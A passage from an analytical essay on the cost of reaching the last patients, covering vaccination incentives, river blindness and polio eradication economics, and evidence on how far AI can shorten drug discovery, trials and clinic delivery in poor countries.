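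Rising coverage also makes each extra child more expensive. In the state of Bauchi, GiveWell estimates that enrolling a child costs $18.21 and that 82 percent of those enrolled would have been vaccinated without the cash. The programme therefore pays for between five and six children to gain one:

cost per extra child = 18.21 / (1 − 0.82) = about $101

GiveWell is unsure of the 82 percent and gives a range of 70 to 94 percent. At 70 percent the cost per extra child vaccinated is $61, and at 94 percent it is $304. The payment works equally well on parents who need it in both cases, but the cost is five times as high at 94 percent because fewer such parents are left. A later grant implies a cost similar to the one at 82 percent. GiveWell's *New Incentives — Extension of Support in Northern Nigeria* (2025) expects $19.1 million to get just over 170,000 more children vaccinated, or about $112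 each.

Much less is known about what happens when a programme ends. The Nigerian trial did not study this. GiveWell's best guess, which it calls highly speculative, is that vaccination would drop by 1 to 3 percent among later children of parents who had been paid, perhaps because the parents had come to expect the money. *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence* found that gains from incentives often faded or were too small to achieve the coverage governments wanted.

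Short drives raise the same doubt. In 2017–18 the Indian government ran a four-month national effort to catch up on missed vaccinations. *Impact of campaign-style delivery of routine vaccines* compared districts that took part with districts that did not, and found that deliveries of 13 infant vaccines rose during the drive. But a four-month rise does little for children born afterwards unless ordinary clinics also improve. Short drives are better suited to a cure for a long-standing illness, because a single drive can clear much of the backlog.

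### Changing the method for one group

Sometimes a programme reaches most of a district but keeps missing one community. In Massangam, a district in western Cameroon, health workers had handed out the drug ivermectin every year for 20 years without ending river blindness, a worm infection spread by blackflies. From 2017 the charity Sightsavers and the health ministry also tested small snips of people's skin for the worm's larvae and gave infected people doxycycline, an antibiotic that cures the infection if taken daily for 35 days.

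Trotignon, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *Cost of implementing a doxycycline test-and-treat strategy for onchocerciasis elimination*, describe how the teams realised during the early rounds that they were struggling to reach semi-nomadic families living in camps. For a round in late 2019 they changed almost every step:

- **Finding people.** Staff asked at each camp where the others were, instead of working from a village list.
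- **Explaining.** They prepared recordings and posters in four languages, and a guide from the semi-nomadic community went with each team.
- **Testing.** The team camped on site with its microscope.
- **Treating.** In the villages a trained volunteer watched patients take every dose. In the camps, staff watched for two days, then left a week's supply and a diary, telephoned twice a week and visited weekly.

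| | Settled villages, 2018 | Semi-nomadic camps, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 1,617 | 748 |
| People tested | 881 | 226 |
| People treated | 204 | 20 |
| Total cost | $79,409 | $69,957 |
| Cost per person tested | $90 | $310 |
| Cost per person treated | $389 | $3,498 |

Treating one person in the camps cost nine times as much as in the villages, but only part of that gap reflects the difficulty of reaching people. Testing one person cost 3.4 times as much. The rest is because only 9 percent of those tested in the camps went on to treatment, compared with 23 percent in the villages, so the cost per treated patient included more negative tests. Programmes that report only the cost per patient treated will make a hard-to-reach group look more expensive whenever its infection rate is lower.

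The new method still left many people out. The teams tested 30 percent of the people they had counted in the camps and 54 percent in the villages, although the same rules excluded young children, pregnant women and the severely ill in both places.

They also used satellite pictures, which led them to two more camps with 11 people in total and cost $8,709. A laboratory rechecked 161 negative skin samples from the camps with a more sensitive genetic test, at a cost of $10,270. It found 14 infections that the microscope had missed, compared with the 20 people already treated. Covid-19 restrictions then delayed treatment for those 14.

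## Working out who pays for the last cases

In western Cameroon, treating one person for river blindness cost nine times as much in the semi-nomadic camps as in the villages. Costs often rise like this near the end of a programme. When the disease is an infection, the usual argument for paying these higher costs is that eradication would let every country stop spending on it.

### Why each case costs more as cases fall

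*The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) adds up what the Carter Center and the WHO spent on Guinea worm. In countries still fighting the worm between 2009 and 2014, the median cost was $31,224 a year for each case that occurred, with a range from $533 to $166,951. From 1986 to 2020, the campaign cost about $11 for each case it prevented. The researchers all worked for the two organisations, so they had a stake in the result.

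The $31,224 is a year's spending divided by that year's cases, so it rises as the campaign succeeds. Most of the spending depends on how many people the programme has to watch, not on how many are ill. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to search a district for cases. With 1,000 cases that is $100 each, and with ten it is $10,000 each. With no cases, the district still has to pay for searches until the WHO certifies the country. Nigeria spent more than $1.6 million in a year on Guinea worm after its last case. War in South Sudan and infected dogs in Chad also raised costs.

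Small programmes also cost more per person, because the same vehicles and training serve fewer people. *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment* (Fitzpatrick, Fleming and colleagues, 2016) compared 34 studies of mass drug administration. In the model, a programme treating a tenth as many people costs about 3.4 times as much per person, other things being equal. The median cost was $0.20 a person, not counting the drugs, but treating 41,509 people for yaws on five remote islands of Vanuatu cost about $8.47 each.

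Polio's figures look even worse. GPEI's 2026 budget is $786 million, and wild and vaccine-derived viruses paralysed at least 213 people in 2025, or about $3.7 million per case. But the programme vaccinates 370 million children a year, at about $2 each. According to GPEI's *Donors & Financing*, donors have given more than $21 billion since 1988, and 20 million people can walk who would otherwise have been paralysed. That is roughly $1,050 per person, not counting what the affected countries spent themselves.

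### The cost of never finishing

Supporters of eradication say the cost of the last cases should be compared with the cost of controlling the disease forever. Suppose control costs $100 million a year. Economists give future spending less weight than spending today, so at a discount rate of 3 percent, the total cost of control is $100 million / 0.03, or about $3.3 billion in today's money. Suppose an eradication campaign costs $300 million a year, $200 million more than control, but ends all spending if it works. If it fails, the country goes back to control.

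| Years the campaign takes | Extra spending, in today's money | Saving if it works, in today's money | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.92 billion | $2.88 billion | 32 percent |
| 10 | $1.71 billion | $2.48 billion | 69 percent |
| 15 | $2.39 billion | $2.14 billion | Loses money even if success is certain |

A longer campaign costs more and delays the savings. The table includes only money. Counting the illness that would continue under control would lower the chance of success needed to justify eradication. Even so, length matters a great deal, and the polio campaign has repeatedly taken longer than planned.

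Published estimates mostly favour eradicating a disease over continuing to control it. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* estimates that, from 2013 to 2045, eradicating river blindness in Africa would cost $2.7 billion and controlling it would cost $4.3 billion, even though the cost of each treatment rises from $1.5 to $3.9 near the end. GPEI's *Global Leaders pledge US$ 1.9 billion in Abu Dhabi to End Polio* (2025) projects that eradicating polio would save more than $33 billion by 2100, compared with fighting outbreaks indefinitely. Both estimates assume that eradication succeeds.

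The Guinea worm result is closer. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared eradication with a cheaper plan of watching for cases and responding to outbreaks. They measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Eradication has about an even chance of being the better buy over the period to 2030 if a year of healthy life is worth $500. A longer period favours eradication. They assumed that eradication would come by 2020, which was too optimistic, but they also assumed that the cheaper plan would keep cases from rising, which may have made that plan look better than it is.

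Expanding treatment faster can also save money. In *How much will it cost to eradicate lymphatic filariasis?*, Kastner, Sicuri and colleagues (2017) estimated that finishing in the countries already giving out drugs would cost $929 million. Covering every affected country would cost $1.29 billion with a slow expansion and $1.24 billion with an immediate one. The saving is only about 4 percent, and an immediate start everywhere would be hard to organise.

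*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) finds that when eradication is possible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a high vaccination rate forever. A country just short of the threshold already pays nearly the full cost of eradication every year, and could stop paying if it vaccinated slightly more people. Polio has been in this expensive position since about 2000.

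### Why families stop buying the vaccine

A company selling a vaccine to families would not eradicate the disease. Philipson (1999) explains why in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, building on work with the economist Pierre-Yves Geoffard.

Suppose vaccination costs a family $2 in fees, time and risk of side effects, and the illness would cost it $200. The family gains from the vaccine only if its chance of infection without it is above 1 percent. As more families vaccinate, the chance falls below 1 percent and the rest stop vaccinating. Unprotected newborns then accumulate, the disease returns and demand recovers. Cutting the total cost to 20 cents lowers the threshold to 0.1 percent, but only a vaccine that costs the family nothing, including time and risk, would remove it.

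Subsidies run into the same problem, because vaccinating the families who qualify lowers the risk for everyone else, who then have less reason to pay for the vaccine. A company with a patent also has a reason to keep its price high, since eradicating the disease would end its market. Philipson concludes that the last step is never worth its cost if only people alive today are counted. Future generations gain the most, and they cannot pay the manufacturer.

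People do not follow this logic exactly. More than 90 percent of American kindergarten children are vaccinated against measles, although few of their parents have ever seen the disease. School rules and habit keep coverage up, which supports Philipson's narrower point that private demand alone is not enough.

### Three countries, one of them unwilling

Governments can pay where families will not, but eradication requires every government to take part. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, calls this a "weakest link" problem because the result depends on the country that does least. The table shows what three invented countries would gain from no longer having the illness or needing to vaccinate against it. They receive these gains only if all three eliminate the disease.

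| Country | Cost of eliminating the disease | Gain if all three succeed | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rich | $20 million | $300 million | +$280 million |
| B, middle-income | $50 million | $90 million | +$40 million |
| C, poor | $120 million | $40 million | –$80 million |
| Together | $190 million | $430 million | +$240 million |

Country C would lose $80 million by taking part, so it stays out, and the other two gain nothing from eradication. If C's gain were $150 million instead of $40 million, a firm agreement that the others would do their part would be enough for it to join. With the figures in the table, somebody has to pay C. A could give it $100 million and still come out $180 million ahead, while C would gain $20 million.

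Uncertainty weakens the deal. If C has only a 50 percent chance of succeeding, A expects $150 million in return for the $120 million it spends, so it should still pay. B expects only $45 million in return for its $50 million, so it should drop out unless A pays B as well.

In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett estimates that a one-time international contribution of about $100 million to smallpox eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone gained enough to justify paying the full $100 million, yet countries donated little. Barrett suggests that each rich country hoped others would pay, and that the savings were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied for them. The WHO cannot punish a government that refuses to take part.

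Money cannot fix every weak link. In Barrett's account, India wanted to get rid of smallpox but lacked the management to do it, a problem donors could help with. However, no one has yet found a payment that would get the Afghan authorities to lift their ban on house-to-house vaccination.

The savings from eradicating polio are also less certain than those from eradicating smallpox. Barrett cites an estimate that the United States would save about $230 million a year if it stopped vaccinating against polio. But many rich countries now use the injected vaccine and may keep it as insurance, which would remove much of their financial reason to help.

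### Polio's budget since 2022

GPEI first expected to need $4.8 billion for 2022 to 2026. In October 2024 it extended its timetable to the end of 2027 for wild virus and the end of 2029 for vaccine-derived type 2 virus. The extension added three years and $2.1 billion to the budget, bringing it to $6.9 billion for 2022 to 2029.

The money then became harder to raise. The United States began withdrawing from the WHO in early 2025, and by May GPEI was $2.3 billion short, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Leaders Pledge $1.9 Billion To Polio Eradication*. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reported a gap of $1.7 billion in October. GPEI cut its planned 2026 spending from about $1.1 billion to $786 million. Its plan cites projections that rich countries' health aid in 2025 and 2026 would fall to levels last seen nearly two decades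 ago.

Afghanistan and Pakistan lost 18 percent of their funding. GPEI hoped to cover most of the loss with fewer staff and shorter campaigns, and it made deeper cuts in places with less polio. Some teams are to stretch supplies by giving as little as a fifth of a dose of injected vaccine, which studies have found still protects children.

In December 2025, donors meeting in Abu Dhabi reduced the gap to $440 million. The Gates Foundation pledged $1.2 billion. The five governments on the list pledged $271 million, more than half of it from Pakistan. The United States pledged $46 million.

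In March 2026 Britain, historically the second-largest government donor, ended its contributions. Global Health NOW's *UK Cuts Imperil Polio Eradication* (2026) puts its usual contribution at $67 million to $134 million a year. If the December estimate counted on that money, losing it for four years would roughly double the gap. A week after the announcement, laboratories found poliovirus in British sewage for the tenth time since 2024, according to ONE Campaign's *Poliovirus detected in UK for the second time this year* (2026).

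More cuts may follow. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the German government's draft budget for 2027 reduces global health spending again, although some legislators oppose it. Polio funding was unsteady even before 2025. In 2021, GPEI faced a proposed 95 percent cut in that year's British contribution (GPEI, 2021).

### Should the last cases wait?

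The case for waiting is that the same money could help more people elsewhere. The cash programme for Nigerian parents gets one more child vaccinated for about $112. At that price, GPEI's 2026 budget would get about 7 million more children vaccinated, half the number of zero-dose children in the world. The real number would be lower, because costs rise as a programme expands and the cash works only where parents can get to a clinic. Measles also now kills far more children than polio does.

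Supporters of finishing eradication reply that polio cases would rise from 52 if the campaign stopped. Malaria and yaws both came back after their campaigns wound down. *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007) used a model of the Indian areas where polio then survived to argue for keeping up intense vaccination, in response to an earlier proposal to settle for control. The paper looks right about India, but the same persistence has not yet eliminated polio in Pakistan or Afghanistan.

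Money taken from polio may not reach other children. Britain cut its polio funding while reducing its whole aid budget by 40 percent. Yvette Cooper, the minister responsible, said Britain would give more to the most effective international organisations (Ravelo, 2026, *UK axes funding for Pandemic Fund and Global Polio Eradication Initiative*). So some of the money may go to better uses, but much of it will no longer be spent on aid.

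The polio programme also does work that could help deliver a new cure. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes Ethiopian volunteers who map migration routes, grazing land and water points to find children whom clinics miss. Donors could pay for these maps directly, so the maps are a stronger reason to keep the network than to keep the goal of eradication.

The dispute over polio therefore depends mainly on how likely eradication is and how soon it would come. Bill Gates told Bloomberg in December 2025 that there was "a reasonable chance of success, not a guarantee". GPEI had aimed to stop wild polio by June 2026, but both countries have reported cases since then. Its plan allowed for an independent review and a new strategy if transmission remained widespread. Such a review would be more useful if it estimated the cost of permanent control as carefully as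 the cost of eradication.

Curing every patient with a non-infectious illness does not end the spending, because other people will fall ill next year. Future savings therefore can't justify the cost of reaching the last patients. The benefit to the patient has to justify the cost of each cure, which is a strong reason to start with the patients who are cheapest to reach.

Always treating the cheapest patients first could leave remote people waiting forever, because new patients keep appearing near the clinics. At the Cameroonian prices, $389,000 would treat 1,000 people in the villages. Setting aside a tenth of that money for the camps would treat 11 people there and 100 fewer in the villages.

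## Judging which steps AI could shorten

A cure goes through seven steps between the idea and the last patient: discovery, trials, approval, manufacture, finding patients, delivery and each patient's consent. AI has clearly shortened discovery. There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026 for the other steps, and some of it is disappointing. Shortening one step also matters less when the others take a long time.

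### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a cure takes 10 years of research and trials and then 20 years of delivery. If AI makes research and trials *a* times faster and delivery *b* times faster, the total in years is

10/a + 20/b

| Change | Research and trials | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Research and trials ten times faster | 1 year | 20 years | 21 years |
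| Delivery twice as fast | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Both | 1 year | 10 years | 11 years |

Doubling the speed of delivery saves more time than making research and trials ten times faster. Even if research were instant, the process would still take 20 years. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

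Testing in people takes up much of the ten years of research and trials. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the usual path from first idea to approval at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for human trials. If human trials take 8.3 of the ten years, doing the other 1.7 years of work ten times faster saves about a year and a half, which cuts the total from 30 years to 28.5.

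The share of time saved depends on how long delivery takes. If delivery took eight years, as it did for hepatitis C in Egypt, instead of 20, making research and trials ten times faster would cut the total from 18 years to 9. If delivery took 50 years, as it did for routine childhood vaccines to reach 90 percent, the total would fall from 60 years to 51.

Saving nine years still matters a lot, because every patient, including the last, gets the cure nine years sooner. If a new treatment would eventually prevent half of the 1.13 million deaths that tuberculosis causes each year, having it nine years earlier would save about 5 million lives. The calculation also assumes that delivery starts only after research has finished, but the two can overlap. For example, Gilead licensed generic makers to produce lenacapavir eight months before the drug's approval.

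### Discovery and trials

The best-documented case of fast discovery is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used AI both to pick the protein to attack and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from choosing the protein to choosing a molecule for further development. *AI in Drug Discovery* says that getting from protein to first human trial often takes three to six years, although that includes some work after the molecule is chosen. Such records need careful reading, because an earlier, widely quoted one left out the time spent developing the AI model, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*.

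Rentosertib then entered trials at the ordinary pace. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the final, phase 3 trial in July. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), about 320 patients in China will each receive a year of treatment, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. AI cannot shorten that year of treatment.

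AI might also produce drugs that fail less often. Phase 1 trials test safety in a few dozen people, and phase 2 trials are the first real test of whether a drug works. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 passed phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical rates of 40 to 65 percent for phase 1 and about 40 percent for phase 2. The AI-discovered drugs therefore did better than past drugs on safety, but about the same on whether they work. However, 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true phase 2 rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

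The phase 1 result may also overstate AI's benefit, because most of these projects chose well-understood biology, where safety problems are rarer. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. If about 8 percent of drugs entering trials win approval, companies test 12 or 13 for each success, and doubling the rate would cut that to about six. Companies could then develop more cures for the same money, but each cure would take as long to reach patients as it does now.

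AI could still shorten trials if it produced drugs with much larger effects. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Phase 2 trials of AI-discovered drugs have not yet shown effects that large. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, lists an AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial.

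The most advanced AI drugs are for psoriasis, lung scarring and severe asthma, none of them mainly a disease of poor countries. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) puts neglected tropical diseases at roughly 12 percent of the world's disease burden and less than 1 percent of research spending. Rethink Priorities expects companies to keep aiming AI at profitable markets unless someone pays them to do otherwise.

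### Approval and manufacture

By October 2026 no AI-discovered drug had full American approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide in mid-March 2027. In two large trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 by combining physics simulations with machine learning. Its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Even with such a large effect, the compound will have taken about seven years to get through testing and review.

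Regulators can also loosen the rules on who may prescribe. On 5 October 2026 the American state of Utah began a pilot in which software from a company called Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), oversight loosens in stages:

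1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The staged design suits countries with few doctors, because most of the work it requires from them comes at the start, when nobody knows the error rate. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If physicians found no serious error in any of them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That rate is tolerable for an acne cream but not for a tuberculosis drug that can damage the liver. A prescription is also of little use to someone who lives hours from a pharmacy.

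AI can help less with manufacturing, where licences and orders have mattered more than technique, as with hepatitis C tablets and lenacapavir. It could help indirectly by designing drugs that last longer, so that factories need to make fewer doses.

### AI in poor countries' clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health. The trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by a company called Penda Health. It randomly divided 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, into two groups. One group used the clinics' ordinary electronic records, and the other used the same records with an AI tool that read their notes and showed a green, yellow or red alert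 with advice. Between April and July 2025 the officers saw 9,691 patients who had joined the trial.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Patient died or went into hospital | 0.4 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure who started treatment | 36 of 153 | 23 of 132 |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test | 92 of 1,578 | 74 of 1,447 |

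After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced treatment failure. Experts who did not know which visits had used AI rated the notes from AI-assisted visits better, with 74 percent higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis. The tool cost four cents a patient.

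The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2026), so a stronger model might do better. But the main weakness was in what happened after the tool gave its advice. Reviewers checked 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them, but officers followed it fully in only 20 percent. The reviewers thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 percent. The table shows that patients also dropped out at later steps. Fewer than a quarter of those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment in either group, and only about one in twenty of those at risk of diabetes had a test.

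Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Deaths and hospital stays are rare in this kind of clinic, so a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit. The tool did help some people. Michigan Public describes an infant whose heart defect a clinical officer says she would have missed without the tool.

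An earlier study of the same tool looked more impressive. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda Health, OpenAI and the local county government, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool. Patients' own reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly.

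A study in Nigeria helps explain why good notes may not lead to healthier patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft a care plan and then revise it after AI feedback. A doctor on site examined the same patients, and laboratories tested them for common conditions. Doctors who only read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The AI relied on the health worker's notes, so it had no information about symptoms that nobody had asked about.

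AI does better where people lack an answer to a question. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. They compared the answers of five AI models with those of local clinicians. According to CHW Central (2026), the models' answers were generally better and far cheaper, and only slightly worse in the local language. The study did not measure patients' health. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation, which paid for the study, and OpenAI announced $50 million for AI tools across 1,000 clinics, according to The Borgen Project.

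The AI tool for finding patients that is closest to routine use reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The WHO recommends it, but *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* rates the supporting evidence as low-certainty. The review found no randomised study in Africa in which an AI tool had improved people's health. X-ray software could still be very useful where there is no radiologist, but it needs electricity, a digital X-ray machine and somebody to treat the people it finds.

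### Why projects stop before they reach patients

Many AI projects for poor communities never get as far as a trial. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, cite an estimate that 72 percent never leave research and development. They interviewed 26 researchers about why. Universities reward new methods and frequent papers, while getting a tool into use takes months of engineering that few journals will publish. One researcher described hiding fieldwork inside a methods paper to get it accepted. Most of those interviewed were academics in rich countries, so the study is weaker evidence about companies and governments.

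Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, describe three other obstacles from their projects: missing data, plans that fail when conditions change, and advice that clashes with what local staff know. In Ethiopia, their software helps the health ministry decide which rural health posts to upgrade. The plan that covers the most people may ignore priorities that officials have never written down, so the team uses language models to turn officials' instructions into rules the planning software can follow. The group also credits its AI with helping to cut drop-out from large phone-based health programmes in India by 30 percent, though staying in a phone programme is only a step towards treatment.

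Basic infrastructure is another limit. In Devex's *GenAI for global health*, staff of two health organisations write that fewer than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity and that 37 percent of people there use the internet. They also argue that smaller models could run on a phone without a connection. Voice-based tools could help too, and PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes one for rural health workers.

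### Products that need less delivery

A product that needs fewer visits shortens delivery whether or not AI helped to make it. In the invented district, which started with 1,000 sick people, a third of those who got the drug never finished the course. A one-dose cure with the same efficacy would raise the number cured from 190 to 285, but it would not help the 700 who did not get both the right diagnosis and the drug.

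Switching to a single dose can also add a step. Vivax malaria parasites stay dormant in the liver, and the illness returns months later. In 2018 American regulators approved tafenoquine, which clears these parasites in one dose, while the older drug takes one or two weeks. But tafenoquine can destroy the red blood cells of people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency, so a health worker has to test each patient's blood first. In remote clinics, the obstacle may shift from getting patients to finish their tablets to finding staff who can run the test.

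Long-acting injections reduce the number of return visits. If each patient had a 90 percent chance of keeping each appointment, then over two years 28 percent would keep all 12 appointments for an injection every two months, 66 percent would keep all four for one every six months, and 81 percent would keep both for a yearly one. Real patients vary more than this, since the same people tend to miss repeatedly. A lenacapavir injection already lasts six months. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to make its asthma antibody last longer, and is testing one injection every six months in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

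Mosquitoes could protect people who never visit a clinic. The mosquitoes that spread dengue are much less able to pass on the virus when they carry the bacterium *Wolbachia*. Infected females pass the bacterium to their young, and uninfected females that mate with infected males have no surviving young, so it spreads by itself once there are enough infected mosquitoes. Adi Utarini and colleagues released infected mosquitoes in 12 of 24 areas of the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, chosen at random, and reported in 2021 that dengue was 77 percent less common there than in the other 12. Brazil's government has adopted the method, and a large factory for the mosquitoes opened there in 2025. Lasting infection has been much harder to achieve in the African mosquitoes that spread malaria.

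Scientists are working on gene drives in mosquitoes to fight malaria. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its young, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. In a well-mixed population, with a drive that copies perfectly and does its carriers no harm, the share of genes *without* the drive is squared in each generation. Starting from 99 percent, it falls to 98, 96 and 92 percent, then to about 8 percent by the eighth generation and below 1 percent by the ninth. A gene drive would therefore be fastest in the final stage, when a health service is slowest. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquito populations in 7 to 11 generations with a drive that makes females sterile. Wild mosquitoes live in scattered villages, and mutations can block the drive, so its spread outdoors would follow the calculation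 less closely.

By the end of 2025 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. As a preliminary test, the research project Target Malaria had released altered mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, but in August 2025 the country's military government stopped the work and ordered the samples destroyed. Campaigners there had objected that the effects were unpredictable. Consent is a harder problem for a gene drive than for a drug, because individual villagers can't opt out and mosquitoes cross borders. One government could therefore make the decision for its neighbours by releasing a gene drive, whereas the difficulty with polio is that one unwilling government can delay eradication for everyone.

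### Would AI labour end the shortage of health workers?

Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Closing that gap would take more than 4 million extra doctors, each with years of training. The Kenyan tool costs four cents a patient, so five AI consultations a year for each of the region's roughly 1.3 billion people would cost about $260 million, a third of the polio programme's budget for 2026. Better advice could matter a great deal, because in poorer countries 60 percent of the deaths that health care could prevent are among people who had already reached a health service.

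Robots strengthen the case. Much of the cost of reaching remote people is staff pay, travel and supervision. Robots would turn up for work every day, unlike many of the nurses in Rajasthan. They could stay in a village for months instead of three days, and could work in places where vaccinators get shot. If they could also build roads, clinics and more robots, cost might stop being much of an obstacle. But no robot can yet do a nurse's rounds in a remote village, so this argument depends on abundant robot labour that health ministries can't yet buy.

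The Sierra Leone vaccination visits cost $33 per person vaccinated, of which transport was 38 percent. If everything except transport became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $15. If transport also became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $3. A programme with the same money could then make many more visits.

Of the five causes of missing people, such labour would reduce **distance** the most, provided somebody kept the machines powered and repaired. It would also cut the **cost in time and money**, since a machine that comes to the door saves the patient a day's wages. But some people do not take up care that is already close. In Sierra Leone most adults stayed unvaccinated even with nurses in their village, and in the Kenyan trial most of the follow-up did not happen even though the officer and the patient were in the same room.

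AI should also shorten the delay caused by **undetected illness** if cheap machines can test everyone, as Egypt did with people and finger-prick kits. **Distrust** is harder to judge. An AI that patiently answers questions in the local language might do better than a hurried vaccinator, but private visits to persuade people made no difference in Sierra Leone. Using a foreign machine to test a child's blood could also revive the suspicions that the CIA's fake vaccination drive left in Pakistan.

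**Insecurity** keeps some vaccination teams out because the work is dangerous, and others because armed groups ban them. Machines would remove the danger to staff but not the bans, and an armed group that forbids vaccinators can shoot down a drone. If machines reached every zero-dose child except the roughly half who live in fragile or conflict-hit places, about 7 million children would still have no vaccines, and coverage of the first dose would rise from 90 percent to about 95. The true gain would probably be larger, because many children in those places miss out for reasons that machines could fix.

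## Checking published forecasts of AI-made cures

Unlike most heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put a number on how far AI-made cures will spread in the poorest countries. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls 5 to 10 years a reasonable time for perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach those countries. Earlier drugs and vaccines offer a way to test both his forecast and newer ones that AI will end disease altogether.

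### Amodei's case

Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, not from the approval of a cure. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. In his view, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and a shortage of talented researchers limits how often such discoveries happen. For example, scientists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He guesses at a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because experiments on cells and animals take time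 however clever the researcher is. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. By contrast, Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months.

His main evidence on delivery is that campaigns eradicated smallpox and brought polio and Guinea worm below 100 cases a year. He thinks AI could plan such campaigns and their logistics better than people do. Some products, such as a one-dose malaria vaccine or a gene drive, would also need much less delivery. He adds that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities.

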